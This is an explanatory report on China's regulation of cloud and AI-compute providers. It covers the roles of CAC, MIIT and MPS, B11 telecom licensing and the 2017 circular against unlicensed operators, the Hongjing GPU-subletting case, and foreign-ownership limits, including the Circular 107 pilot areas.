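# How China controls cloud providers through telecom licences, real-name verification and security reviews

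## Who regulates cloud services in China, and under which laws

Cloud computing companies own computers and sell the use of processing power, storage and software over a network. Mondaq's *云上方圆（一）*, the first part of a Chinese legal guide to the cloud, cites an estimate by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, that the mainland Chinese market was worth 828.8 billion yuan (about US$120 billion) in 2024, up 34.4 percent from the year before.

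China has no statute or licence specifically for cloud services. Mondaq's *云上方圆（二）*, the second part of the same guide, starts from the position that a company must break its service down by function and check each function against the existing categories of telecom business. A company that rents out computing power therefore answers to several authorities at once, under rules that mostly predate the AI boom and cover networks of every kind. Those rules apply only on the mainland, with Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan treated as outside the border.

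### What a cloud provider sells

The most basic product is infrastructure as a service. The customer rents a server, disk space or network capacity, and increasingly the graphics processors (GPUs) that train and run AI models. The provider keeps the hardware running, while the customer installs the operating system and decides who may log in and what to run. Platform as a service adds databases and tools for developing and deploying applications, so the customer writes only its own program. With software as a service, the customer logs in to a finished application, such as a payroll system. A newer product, model as a service, gives access to a trained AI model. According to Mondaq's *云上方圆（五）*, a later part of the guide, which covers banks, providers usually charge for GPU capacity by the instance, by volume or by time, and for models by the number of calls or the amount of text processed.

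These differences matter to anyone who wants to learn about customers through their provider, because a provider can report only what it can see. A company that rents out bare servers knows the account holder, the type of machine and the hours of use, but may know little about the program running on it. A company that hosts a finished application runs the program itself.

A data centre that rents out racks supplies floor space, power, cooling and a connection. The customer brings its own servers, or leases particular ones, and operates them. A cloud provider instead owns a pool of machines and uses software to divide it among many customers, who take more or less as their needs change. Chinese telecom rules put both businesses in one category, internet data-centre services, which require a B11 licence. Within that category, cloud computing is legally called "internet resource collaboration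 service". AppInChina's *What is China's B11 (IDC) License and Who Needs One?* quotes the official definition in English, under which customers share resources, use them on demand and can expand at any time. The industry's labels for types of cloud service (infrastructure, platform and software) have no legal force.

### The three regulators

Under Article 9 of the Cybersecurity Law, the main statute in this field, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) coordinates the supervision of networks. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which is the State Council's telecom department, and the police under the Ministry of Public Security (MPS) each supervise networks within their own remit.

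MIIT licenses telecom services and has an office in each province. Cloud and data-centre services count as value-added telecom services, which companies sell over telecom networks on top of basic carriage, so a provider has to deal with MIIT before it has any customers. The ministry wants to know who is selling capacity and from which facilities, and to keep out unfit sellers. It also regulates how providers charge: 李 (2026), in *工业和信息化部发文规范互联网数据中心业务计费管理*, reported on 5 December that MIIT had issued rules on how data-centre companies bill. MIIT also promotes the industry. City News Service's *China's Telecom Blueprint Pairs 6G Ambitions With AI Infrastructure Push* reports that the ministry's telecom plan for 2026–2030 sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030 (one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second). That target gives MIIT an obvious reason not to let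 licensing severely restrict supply.

CAC is concerned more with risks large enough to affect the state than with who sells computing power. These risks include banned content, mass data leaks and important systems that depend on unsafe suppliers. It supervises online content and leads cybersecurity review, the national-security check on certain purchases. Since 1 November 2025 it has also had detailed rules for reporting cybersecurity incidents. In 环球网's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问*, a CAC official explained that anyone who builds or runs a network on the mainland, or provides services over one, must report incidents. These include harm from attacks, software faults, human causes and natural disasters. CAC is both a Party and a state body. It shares its staff with the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*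 lists as a principal drafter of the Cybersecurity Law.

The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which oversees the police, runs the Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS). The scheme grades networks from 1 to 5 by the harm their failure would cause, and through it the police learn which systems exist, how much depends on them and who is responsible for each. MPS also investigates crime, for which it needs names and logs. On 31 January 2026 it published a 68-article draft law on cybercrime that would bring the real-name rules for telecoms, the internet and banking into one framework. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026), a March critique of the draft, warned that the law would strengthen the authorities' ability to trace one user across platforms.

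Other bodies have smaller roles. Operators must assist the national security agencies as well as the police. Industry regulators can set conditions for the companies they supervise, and the central bank and three other financial authorities have circulated draft rules that would apply supply-chain security requirements to banks' purchases of cloud services.

### Laws, regulations, measures, circulars and standards

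Chinese rules are ranked, and a lower rule may not contradict a higher one. Laws, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes, rank below the constitution. They include the Cybersecurity Law, which the law firm CMS (2025) groups with the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as the three fundamental statutes for anything online.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank below statutes. A recent example is 国务院's *网络数据安全管理条例* (2024), the regulation on network data security, which is based on those three statutes and took effect in January 2025. The Telecommunications Regulations have the same rank and are the basis for cloud licensing. The Cybersecurity Law, which came later, does not determine who needs a telecom licence.

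Ministries write the third rank of rules, usually called "measures". One example is CAC's Cybersecurity Review Measures (translated into English by Creemers and Webster, 2022, in *Translation*). Below these are circulars and notices, which Chinese lawyers call normative documents. They contain much of what a cloud provider deals with from day to day. They include the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Classification Catalogue of Telecommunications Services* (2015), which places cloud services in the data-centre category, and Circular 107 of April 2024, which opened four pilot areas to full foreign ownership. A circular cannot create a new penalty, but it still has force because the ministry that writes it also controls the licence.

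Standards are technical specifications and fall outside this hierarchy. National standards with the prefix GB are mandatory, while those with GB/T are recommended (the T stands for *tuijian*, "recommend"). Articles 11, 24 and 25 of the Cybersecurity Law require compliance only with the mandatory requirements of national standards, so on paper a company may ignore a recommended one.

In practice, cloud providers in China often have to follow standards that are only recommended. The clearest case is the Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS), whose duties Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law imposes on every network operator. The scheme's baseline technical requirements are set out in GB/T 22239, a recommended standard. Testing firms score systems against it, the police rely on the scores, and Article 61 provides fines for operators that fall short of Article 23. An operator could in principle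 meet its duty some other way, but it would have to persuade an inspector who is working from the standard. Customers can also make a recommended standard a condition of sale by writing it into a tender, as a bank might with JR/T 0166-2020, the Chinese financial sector's standard for cloud architecture.

### The Cybersecurity Law and its new numbers

The Standing Committee adopted the 79-article Cybersecurity Law on 7 November 2016, and it took effect on 1 June 2017. CAC published the first draft amendments in 2022 and a new draft in March 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. The Standing Committee passed the final version on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026.

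The amendment mainly changed the penalties. According to Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the maximum fine for an ordinary operator that fails to protect its network rose from 100,000 yuan to 2 million where the failure has grave consequences, such as a large-scale leak. For operators of critical infrastructure, it rose from 1 million yuan to 10 million in the most serious cases. The amendment also extended the law's reach abroad from attacks on critical infrastructure to any foreign activity that endangers China's cybersecurity. A new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to strengthening its monitoring of AI risks, but places no duty on cloud providers.

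For a reader of older commentary, the nuisance is the numbering. The legislature inserted a new Article 3, on the leadership of the Communist Party, and the new Article 20 on AI. Old Articles 3 to 18 therefore moved up by one, and from old Article 19 onward the duties moved up by two:

- graded protection, formerly Article 21, is now Article 23;
- real identity, formerly 24, is now 26;
- assistance to the police and national security agencies, formerly 28, is now 30;
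- security review of purchases, formerly 35, is now 37.

The shortcut doesn't work for the chapter on penalties, because the drafters merged some articles and added others. For example, the fine for neglecting real-name checks moved from Article 61 to Article 64.

The amendment of the Cybersecurity Law renumbered some articles, so even recent documents can give outdated numbers. The CAC official who explained the incident-reporting rules cited Article 25 as their basis, but that article became Article 27 a few weeks later. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), long a standard English version, has the old numbers throughout. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), an English text of the amended law from a research centre at Georgetown University, is reliable up to Article 69 apart from an outdated cross-reference in Article 36. It omits the official Article 70, which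 punishes operators for obstructing inspections or refusing to help the police, and misnumbers several later articles. JETRO's *国家安全保障に係る主要な法制度* (2026), a Japanese translation by Japan's trade-promotion agency, includes Article 70. The fine is 50,000 to 500,000 yuan where the operator will not correct its conduct or the case is serious.

### Who has to comply

Most duties in the Cybersecurity Law fall on the "network operator", which Article 78 defines as the owner or manager of a network or a provider of network services. The same article defines a network as any system of computers or other terminals and related equipment that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges and processes information under set rules. These definitions cover many businesses besides telecom companies, including cloud providers and shops that run their ordering systems on rented servers. A provider and its tenant (a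 customer whose systems run on the provider's equipment) each have their own duties, so a shop keeps its duties when it moves to the cloud.

A much smaller group has extra duties. Article 33 covers critical information infrastructure, meaning systems in fields such as telecoms and information services, energy, transport, water, finance, public services and e-government whose damage, failure or data leakage could severely endanger national security, people's livelihoods or the public interest. The regulator of each industry identifies these systems and notifies their operators, which then become critical information infrastructure operators. They must vet staff in key security posts, test their networks at least once a year, and keep personal information and important data on the mainland unless they have a genuine need to send the data abroad and pass a security assessment. A large cloud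 provider may be designated, since the list includes telecoms and information services.

These rules create five controls, each covering something different. They are easy to confuse because one company may face several of them in the same month.

| Control | What it bears on | Regulator | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom licence (B11) | The provider | MIIT | Telecommunications Regulations; 2015 Catalogue |
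| Foreign-ownership cap | The provider's shareholders | MIIT | State Council rules on foreign-invested telecom companies; Circular 107 for the pilot areas |
| Real-name verification | The customer | MIIT and MPS | Cybersecurity Law, Article 26 |
| MLPS grade | Each system | MPS | Cybersecurity Law, Article 23 |
| Cybersecurity review | The purchase | CAC, with other departments | Cybersecurity Law, Article 37 |

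A single contract can fall under all of these rules. Suppose a Shanghai company that is 60 percent foreign-owned rents GPUs to an electricity grid operator, whose regulator has notified it that it runs critical infrastructure. The company needs a telecom licence, which it can get only through the pilot because of its foreign ownership. It must also verify its customer's identity. Its cloud platform needs a security grade, and so does the system the grid operator runs on it. If the purchase might affect national security, the grid operator, as the buyer, must undergo a review.

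## When renting out computing power requires a telecom licence

Article 7 of China's Telecommunications Regulations, which the State Council issued in September 2000, requires any organisation or individual running a telecom business of any kind to hold a licence. The Regulations divide telecom business into basic and value-added services, and MIIT's Catalogue lists the services in each category. A company that rents out GPUs therefore needs a licence if its business matches an entry in the Catalogue.

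### What category B11 covers

The current Catalogue dates from 2015. MIIT's June 2019 amendment only added 5G to the basic services. *A Legal Guide to the Internet Data Center Industry* (2020), a collection of articles by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, reproduces the wording of category B11, which has two parts.

The older part describes an operator that uses machine-room facilities and does business by outsourcing or rental. It covers:

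- housing customers' servers and other network equipment, and maintaining, configuring and managing them;
- renting out equipment such as servers and database systems, and the storage space on it;
- leasing communication lines and outbound bandwidth to customers as an agent;
- other application services.

The newer part, which MIIT added in 2015, covers cloud services under the name "internet resource collaboration service". The operator uses equipment and resources set up on top of a data centre to provide services over the internet or another network. These include storing data, providing an environment for developing internet applications, and deploying and running those applications. Users share the resources and draw on them on demand.

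Neither part mentions AI or specialised chips, and the cloud definition, which reads like a description of hosting websites and apps, doesn't list raw computation. This hardly matters for a company that rents out whole GPU servers, since the older part covers server rental. A company that sells a fraction of a GPU by the hour has to look to the cloud definition, whose on-demand wording closely fits that service and whose list of services is open-ended. Chinese lawyers do not treat the omission as an exemption. The Mondaq guide tells providers of infrastructure and platform services to start from B11, and it names computing power alongside servers and storage as things a company may not simply rent to outsiders.

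A B11 licence does not always cover both parts. According to Han Kun's *风起“云”涌，互联网数据中心（IDC）不可不说的“秘密”（二）*, an article by another Chinese law firm, the telecom authority marks the licence if the holder may offer only resource collaboration, or everything except resource collaboration. A company licensed to rent out racks should therefore check its licence for such a mark before selling cloud servers.

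Cloud companies often need other categories too, depending on what they bundle with the servers.

| Category | What the company sells | Where it turns up in a cloud business |
|---|---|---|
| B12, content delivery network | Storage of customers' content on servers close to their users | Faster video, downloads and websites |
| B13, domestic virtual private network | Private links over shared networks within China | Connecting a customer's offices to its cloud servers |
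| B14, internet access | Connection to the internet | Bandwidth sold with the servers |
| B21, online data and transaction processing | Systems that process data or transactions for users online | Trading platforms |
| B25, information services | Publishing, searching, exchanging, processing or protecting information online | Some subscription software |

Han Kun notes that some data-centre operators apply for B11 and B14 together, because they sell the connection along with the rack.

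### How a company gets the licence

An applicant whose business will cover two or more provinces applies to MIIT, while one staying within a single province applies to the telecom authority there. The licence lists the services, the area they cover and the location of the machine rooms.

The financial conditions are modest. Under MIIT's licensing measures of July 2017, the applicant must be a company with registered capital of at least 1 million yuan (about US$145,000) to operate in a single province, or 10 million yuan to operate in a wider area. It also needs funds and professional staff suited to the business, as well as premises, facilities and a technical plan.

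MIIT had already added conditions for data centres and internet access in Notice No. 552 of November 2012. Earlier that year the ministry had promised private Chinese investors clearer rules for entering both businesses, and it took applications under the notice from 1 December. The requirements cover funds, staff, premises, facilities, technical plans and information security. MIIT also required older licence holders to meet them. Those that had not done so by the end of March 2017 had to promise in writing to comply by the end of that year.

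The technical evaluation is the demanding part of an application. A new applicant has to build a system for registering websites, IP addresses and domain names, a platform for managing its network resources, and an information-security management system, described in a later section. Its machine room must also meet requirements for safe operation. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state institute that produced the market estimate in the previous section, helps with the assessments. An operator that moves into a new province, or opens another machine room in a province it already serves, must pass an evaluation for the addition.

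The Regulations give the authority 60 days to decide on a value-added licence. The licence lasts five years, and the holder must apply to renew it 90 days before it expires. The holder also reports to the authority in the first quarter of every year on the previous year's business. In 2017, this report replaced a yearly inspection.

### The 2017 circular against unlicensed operators

In January 2017 MIIT set out to clean up the market with its *Notice on Cleaning Up and Regulating the Internet Access Service Market* (2017), which the legal database China Justice Observer lists as still valid nationwide. Outside China the circular is known mainly for restricting private cross-border lines, including virtual private networks. Most of it concerns licences. CBL's *China Internet Services Market Regulations*, an English translation, sets out four practices that provincial telecom authorities had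 to pursue:

- operating a data-centre, internet-access or content-delivery business without a licence;
- placing machine rooms or servers outside the area named in the licence;
- selling services the licence does not cover;
- leasing or lending a licence, or the resources that come with it, to an unlicensed company, including under the label of technical cooperation.

MIIT also banned what Chinese regulators call layer-upon-layer subletting. A data-centre or internet-access company may not sublet the IP addresses, bandwidth or other network access resources it has acquired to another company that uses them to run the same kind of business. A licensed company may still sell to customers who use the capacity themselves, and the rule mentions addresses and bandwidth but not servers or chips. The ban probably exists because each extra layer makes it harder for the carrier that supplies a line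 to know who is using it.

Suppliers are responsible for much of the enforcement. A telecom company must check whether a customer that wants IP addresses or bandwidth for a data-centre business holds a licence, and refuse if it doesn't. Licensed data centres may not use access resources or network facilities from unlicensed sources. An unlicensed cloud company may therefore be refused bandwidth before any inspector visits.

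The circular also applied the 2015 definition to existing cloud sellers. Some companies had obtained data-centre licences under the older rules and were already selling cloud or content-delivery services. (CBL translates the cloud part as "network services".) They had until 31 March 2017 to promise in writing to obtain the proper licence by the end of the year. From 1 January 2018, those without it had to stop selling these services.

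Article 69 of the Telecommunications Regulations sets the penalty for operating without a licence or beyond its scope. The authority confiscates the illegal income and adds a fine of three to five times that amount. If the income is below 50,000 yuan, or there is none, the fine is between 100,000 and 1 million yuan. In serious cases the authority can also suspend the business. A company that earned 2 million yuan from unlicensed rentals would lose that sum and be fined another 6 to 10 million yuan.

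Under the 2017 circular, a licence holder that refuses to correct its conduct faces a legal investigation. Major violations go on its credit record, and the authority can refuse to renew its licence. Companies with such a record must keep serving their existing customers but may not accept new ones, which might hurt a growing cloud business more than a fine.

MIIT left enforcement to the provincial authorities, with telephone hotlines for complaints, quarterly reports to the ministry and random checks from Beijing. In its 2026–2030 plan for the telecom sector, published in September 2026, the ministry promises to speed this up with a digital file on each company and software that detects signs of violations and shares them with provincial offices. These are still goals, which suggests that the authorities have so far depended heavily on inspections and complaints.

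### Who counts as an operator

The Catalogue describes services, and whoever operates them as a business must hold a licence. Chinese lawyers combine these two points into a working test, stated most clearly in the Mondaq guide. A company needs a B11 licence if, as a business, it continuously supplies third parties with data-centre resources, computing or storage, or with an environment for developing, deploying and running applications. In the guide's examples, the operator also keeps control of the machines or platform while customers use them. The title of the contract does not determine whether a company needs a licence.

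A company that runs a private cloud only for itself supplies no third party and needs no telecom licence for it. Examples are a manufacturer that builds a data centre to run its own design software, or a bank that trains models on its own machines. Mondaq says, more cautiously, that a cloud serving only one corporate group does not automatically count as telecom business. The caution makes sense, because a subsidiary that pays for the service is a separate legal person. The exemption ends once the company regularly sells capacity to outsiders under its own name.

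A contractor that sets up a private cloud in a customer's building, tests it and hands it over has sold a one-off project. It can keep maintaining the system without becoming a cloud operator, since the customer now controls the machines. If the contractor keeps the servers on its own premises and gives the customer a login, it is continuously supplying resources it controls, even if the contract is labelled "system integration".

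Lawyers disagree most about software sold by subscription. A customer who logs in to a payroll program is paying for software rather than servers, so B11 is usually not the closest match, but the program may still count as an information service under B25. Mondaq suggests that the provider ask first whether it offers an internet information service at all, then whether it does so commercially, and finally which kind of information service it is and whether a special regime applies, as for news, education or medicines. A browser-based calculator is hard to describe as an information service, while a program through which users publish or search for information looks much more like one. Payroll software, which processes information, falls somewhere between.

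**A reseller under its own brand.** A sales agent runs little risk if it only finds customers for a licensed cloud company, which signs the contract, provides the service and collects the money. But if a reseller puts its own name on the product, promises a level of service, opens accounts, allocates capacity, handles faults and sends the bill, the authorities may treat it as an operator, according to Mondaq, even if it owns none of the servers. The licensed company also faces a risk, because the 2017 circular forbids passing a licence or its resources to an unlicensed operator under the cover of technical cooperation. Before signing, both sides need to know whether customers can tell who provides the service, who keeps their data and logs, and who reports security incidents.

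An investor without a B11 licence may own a data centre's land, building, electrical and cooling systems and even its racks, and lease them to a licensed operator for rent, equipment fees or technical-service fees. It should not sign service contracts with the operator's customers, guarantee availability, charge for hosting, or control customers, prices and the allocation of capacity behind the scenes. Foreign investors often use this arrangement because of the ownership limits covered in the next section, but the same restrictions apply to a Chinese property company without a B11 licence.

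### Subletting idle AI chips

A start-up that bought GPU servers to train a model may want to earn money from the idle machines once training is finished. Whether it needs a telecom licence depends on how it does so.

If a company keeps the servers in its own racks and rents other companies access over the internet by the hour, it meets every part of the test. The Catalogue has no exception for small quantities, spare capacity or AI chips, and neither it nor the Regulations set a minimum number of customers or months. Lending a few machines to a research partner for two weeks would probably not count as a continuous business, but offering them on a website with a price list almost certainly would.

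The start-up could instead hand its machines to a licensed cloud company that sells the capacity under its own name and deals with the customers. The cloud company is then the operator, and the start-up is like a landlord. The start-up should supply only the hardware, because the 2017 circular bars licensed companies from using bandwidth or IP addresses from an unlicensed source. If the start-up rents GPUs from a cloud company and resells access to them at a markup, it is in the same position as the own-brand reseller.

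Another option is to deliver the servers to the other company's machine room and charge monthly rent. Something close to this has become a large business. 中伦律师事务所's *关于宏景科技股份有限公司2025年度向特定对象发行A股股票的补充法律意见书（一）* (2025), a legal opinion that Zhong Lun prepared for a share issue, describes the business of Hongjing Technology, a listed company that used to install "smart city" systems. Hongjing began selling computing power in 2023, and by the first half of 2025 this brought in 91 percent of its revenue. In September 2025 it was running 756 AI servers. It owned 307 of them and rented the other 449 from suppliers to rent out again.

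Hongjing rents servers from a company in Lianyungang, a port city in eastern China, for 45,700 yuan each per month and rents them out for 49,000. Its contract with the supplier runs for 60 months, but the customer has signed for only 12, so Hongjing bears the risk that nobody will want the machines afterwards. In another deal, it pays 73,000 yuan per server and charges 78,200, plus 648,900 yuan a month for each set of networking equipment. Its customers are mainly telecom carriers, such as China Mobile's subsidiary in Ningxia, and companies that build AI computing centres.

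The Shenzhen Stock Exchange asked why these customers did not rent directly, whether the subletting breached Hongjing's contracts, and whether Hongjing was really just providing finance. The lawyers answered that the contracts did not forbid subletting and that the suppliers knew who the end customers were. They added that Hongjing replaced disks and network cards, adapted the software and connected the servers into working clusters, which a lender would not do. They also named four other listed companies that rent servers from suppliers to provide computing services. The exchange's question about this business had twelve points, none of them about whether it needed a telecom licence.

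That silence proves little, since an exchange reviewing a share issue cares mostly about revenue and risk. There is still a reasonable argument that Hongjing needs no B11 licence for such deals. The suppliers usually deliver the servers to the customer's own computing centre, and the Catalogue defines B11 in terms of an operator that uses machine-room facilities to serve its users. On that reading, Hongjing leases and maintains equipment, and the company that runs the computing centre is the operator. However, the same definition expressly includes renting out servers, and Hongjing's customers pay for a continuing "computing service" with guaranteed repairs. A start-up that copied the model would be wise to ask its provincial telecom authority first. If it kept the machines in its own racks, it could no longer argue that the customer was the operator.

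### Has MIIT written rules for renting AI compute?

MIIT had not changed the Catalogue for AI by late 2026. The September plan says only that the ministry will "study" a revision, and it gives no date. The plan also promises rules for commercial trials of new telecom services, which might eventually let unusual compute businesses start legally before the Catalogue covers them.

The industry has begun to use its own categories. *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）*, an April 2026 report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信通院), describes "intelligent computing services", which pool GPUs and similar chips and supply them on demand over the internet. It puts the Chinese market for these services at more than 130 billion yuan in 2025 and excludes data-centre business from the category. In its account, a data centre sells racks and a cloud sells virtual servers, whereas an intelligent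 computing service can sell a finished training run or a number of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

The report does not give GPU companies permission to operate without a B11 licence. It uses "data-centre business" to mean only buildings and racks, whereas the Catalogue has included cloud services in the same category since 2015. The report itself counts cloud services as one component of intelligent computing. A research institute, even one that helps MIIT with its evaluations, cannot exempt anyone from the Telecommunications Regulations.

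It does point to a real gap, though. Some companies now buy model access and computing capacity from many suppliers, put a single interface in front, and sell tokens. These companies own no data centre and may have built no model. The older part of B11 fits them badly and the cloud definition only somewhat better, while B25 might apply because they process information for users online. Under Mondaq's approach to resellers, a company that sells tokens in its own name, opens the accounts and sends the bills looks like a telecom operator, but it is less clear which licence it should hold. That would be a good reason for MIIT to finish its study.

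The documents MIIT has issued concern connecting and counting computing power. Its 2025 Compute Interconnection Action Plan calls for common standards and identifiers so that customers can find and use public computing capacity from different suppliers, and aims to connect most of that capacity by 2028. In January 2026 the ministry ordered automated monitoring of computing resources. According to a state television report, the goal is to cover all 31 mainland provinces and the main computing companies by the end of the year. In February the ministry invited applications to build regional and industry hubs under a national hub that was already running, 李万晨曦 (2026) reported in *Securities Daily*.

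Under Shanghai's notice on industry hubs, each hub obtains unique identification codes from the national hub. Computing resources enter the network and the market under those codes, and trading follows common rules. An identification code does not replace a licence, and the notice does not say that unlisted capacity is illegal. A company could hold a B11 licence without joining a hub.

MIIT's plan for 2026–2030 lists rules on compute interconnection, service quality and responsibility for safe operation as work to be done. A start-up with idle GPUs still has to rely on definitions from 2015 to determine whether it needs a licence to rent them out.

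## How much of a Chinese cloud business a foreign company may own

In most of mainland China, MIIT generally refuses to grant a B11 licence to a data-centre or cloud company with any foreign shareholder. Qualifying investors from Hong Kong and Macao may own up to half of such a company. Since late 2024, companies in four pilot areas have been able to apply with 100 percent foreign ownership.

### What China opened when it joined the WTO

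The limits date from 2001, when China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO). Each member lists the service sectors it will open to companies from other members, and on what terms. China's list, the *Schedule of Specific Commitments on Services*, names seven kinds of value-added telecom service: email, voice mail, online information and database retrieval, electronic data interchange, enhanced fax, code and protocol conversion, and online data processing. At first, foreign companies could own up to 30 percent of a joint venture, and only in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. The limit rose to 49 percent within a year, when 14 more cities opened, and to 50 percent within two years, when the geographic limits ended.

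China publishes a "negative list" of sectors in which it restricts foreign investment. 卢在光 and 李潜 (2024), two lawyers at Han Kun, describe the telecom entry then in force in *《关于开展增值电信业务扩大对外开放试点工作的通告》快评*. That entry limited foreign investors to the services that China had opened under its WTO commitments, and capped their share of most value-added services at 50 percent. The commitments did not cover data-centre services, so foreign investors could not own any share of a data-centre business. The same ban applied to cloud services because MIIT had classified them as data-centre services.

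WTO commitments are a minimum, so China could have opened data centres to foreign investors at any time. It went further than its commitments in other services. For example, MIIT allowed full foreign ownership of e-commerce platforms nationwide in 2015, and the negative list also exempts call centres from the cap.

China's WTO schedule also covers computer services, under a separate heading from telecoms. There, China set no limits on foreign companies that set up in the country to sell "time-sharing", an older name for selling time on a computer that many customers use at once. This sounds much like cloud computing, but the commitment has been of little use to foreign cloud companies because MIIT classes their business as telecoms.

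### The 2022 revision

Article 6 of the State Council's *Administrative Provisions on Foreign-funded Telecommunications Enterprises* (2022) sets the 50 percent cap. For basic services, such as running a phone network, the ceiling is 49 percent. If foreign investors exceed the cap, MIIT orders the company to correct this by a deadline and fines it between 100,000 and 500,000 yuan. A company that misses the deadline loses its licence. Applicants must declare both the size of their foreign investors' shares and how much control those investors have.

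Han Kun's *Highlights of the 2022 Amendment* (2022) explains what the latest revision changed. Until then, the main foreign investor in a value-added telecom company had to show "a good track record and operational experience" in the business. The rules did not define this, so officials decided case by case, using applicants' descriptions and screenshots of websites they had run. Purely financial investors were likely to fail this test. The State Council dropped this requirement for value-added services, abolished preliminary approvals and cut the time for a decision from 90 days to 60.

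The revision also added the words "unless otherwise prescribed by the State" to the ownership cap. MIIT and several local governments had already been making exceptions, and the new wording gave these a clearer legal basis. The revision did not open data centres to foreign investors, but it made other telecom licences easier for them to get. At the end of 2019, 191 foreign-invested companies held Chinese telecom licences. By the end of March 2024 there were 1,926, according to Yicai Global's *China Lifts Foreign Ownership Caps on Some Telecom Services*. The easier conditions probably explain part of that tenfold rise.

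### The Hong Kong and Macao exception

Companies from Hong Kong and Macao count as foreign investors in telecoms, but they have had better terms than other foreigners under the Closer Economic Partnership Arrangement (CEPA), a pair of trade agreements between the mainland and the two cities. Under it, they may own up to 50 percent of a mainland data-centre company.

Few investors could use the exception. According to Han Kun's 2020 article on foreign investment in data centres, the investor had to form a joint venture, have done substantial business in Hong Kong or Macao for at least three years, and have experience in value-added telecoms. The telecom regulator in its home city had to certify the nature and scope of that business. A newly registered holding company did not qualify, and most Hong Kong investors lacked the telecoms experience.

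Of the 191 foreign-invested telecom companies at the end of 2019, only 12 had permission to run data centres, and all of their direct foreign shareholders were Hong Kong companies. Some of these shareholders were subsidiaries of groups based elsewhere. A Hong Kong subsidiary of the Japanese telecom group NTT held 49 percent of a Shanghai data-centre company, and one owned by the French IT company Atos held 49 percent of a cloud company. A multinational with an established Hong Kong business could therefore sometimes invest despite the ban.

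Hainan, the island province in the far south, added its own exception in February 2021. Any foreign investor could fully own a data-centre company there, as long as the company kept its facilities on the island and served only customers in Hainan or abroad.

### Owning the building without running the service

Foreign investors were banned from operating data centres, so they bought the property and rented it to licensed operators, as Chinese landlords without a B11 licence did.

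Han Kun's example is Equinix, a large American data-centre company. In 2012 it paid US$230.5 million for Asia Tone, a Hong Kong operator with data centres in Hong Kong, Singapore and Shanghai, where one was still under construction. Equinix then agreed to run the new Shanghai site with a Chinese licence holder, Datang Gohigh's information technology subsidiary. The site opened in March 2013 with about 900 racks, and by early 2020 the partners had four data centres in the city. In 2018 they also founded a joint company, each contributing half the capital. It provides support services to data centres and does no telecom business, so it needed no licence.

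Investors who want more control use a variable interest entity, or VIE. A Chinese company holds the licence. The founders or trusted individuals own that company on paper, but the foreign investor's mainland subsidiary controls it through contracts. Han Kun lists these as an exclusive cooperation agreement, an option to buy all the shares, a pledge of those shares and a power of attorney. There may also be a loan to the nominal owners and a letter of consent from their spouses. White & Case's *Breaking barriers*, a law firm's guide to the pilot, describes VIEs as widely used for data centres, particularly by companies listed abroad.

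If the nominal owners of a variable interest entity (VIE) stop cooperating, the foreign investor has to ask a Chinese court or arbitrator to enforce contracts meant to get around a Chinese ownership limit. A foreign cloud company can avoid that risk by licensing its brand and technology to an operating partner, as Amazon and Microsoft do, but then the partner is the legal provider of the service.

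### The Circular 107 pilot

Circular 107, which MIIT issued in April 2024, removes the ownership limits on data centres and several other services in four areas. White & Case gives the exact boundaries:

- the whole municipality of Beijing;
- the whole municipality of Shenzhen;
- Pudong New Area and the Lin-gang Special Area in Shanghai;
- Hainan province, apart from Sansha, which administers islands in the South China Sea.

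Before companies could apply under the circular, each local government had to write a plan and show that it could supervise them. MIIT approved all four plans on 23 October 2024 and then began to take applications.

卢 and 李 compared the rules for each service before and after the circular. The table follows their comparison, with some detail from *A prelude to more liberalisation*, a summary by another law firm, Bird & Bird.

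| Service | Foreign share outside the pilot | Foreign share in a pilot area |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and cloud (B11) | None; Hong Kong and Macao investors up to 50% | Up to 100% |
| Content delivery networks (B12) | None; Hong Kong and Macao investors up to 50% | Up to 100% |
| Internet access (B14) | Generally none; wider access for Hong Kong and Macao investors and in some areas | Up to 100%, for customers in the same area |
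| Online data and transaction processing (B21) | Up to 50%; e-commerce up to 100% | Up to 100% |
| App stores and other publishing platforms (B25) | Up to 50%; app stores may exceed this in free-trade zones | Up to 100% |
| Information protection and processing (B25) | Up to 50% | Up to 100% |
| Search, online communities and instant messaging (B25) | Up to 50% | Up to 50% |

The pilot leaves in place the ban on foreign investment in online news, publishing, video and most other internet culture businesses. It is fairly clear that MIIT was willing to let foreigners own machines and process data, but much less willing to let them own online services where the Chinese public reads, watches or talks. Circular 107 also leaves out domestic virtual private networks (B13), so a foreign-owned cloud company cannot use the pilot to sell private links along with its servers.

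A company in the pilot must have its registered address and its facilities in the same area, whether it buys or rents the equipment. It may serve customers throughout China, but it may sell internet access only within the area and only through the basic carriers' equipment. A content delivery company may not buy or rent facilities elsewhere to speed up its service, which removes most of the benefit because content delivery depends on being close to users. The rule on facilities probably exists to make supervision easier, since one local MIIT office can inspect both the company and its machines.

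MIIT may also reduce the services covered by the pilot in an area, or end it there early, if companies often break the law, risks build up, or the authorities cannot guarantee supervision. The local government would then have to arrange for customers to move elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *China Pilots Relaxed Foreign Ownership Limits* calls this language novel and suggests it might put off cautious investors. The clause applies to a whole area, so a company with a clean record could lose its business because of other companies there.

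### A European provider in Shanghai

Suppose a Dutch company that rents out GPU servers wants to sell to mainland customers under its own name. It founds a wholly owned subsidiary in Pudong. A subsidiary across the Huangpu River in Shanghai's old city centre would not qualify.

Local officials told White & Case that they expect every foreign applicant to have registered capital of 10 million yuan, though the written rules require this only of companies operating in more than one province. A new company must also prove that it has paid social insurance for at least three employees for a month. Its servers must be in Pudong or Lin-gang, in its own building or in rented space.

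The subsidiary applies through MIIT's website. The ministry's Shanghai office reviews the application first, and inspectors may visit the site to check that the equipment exists. MIIT makes the final decision. The first approvals came about four months after the pilot launched.

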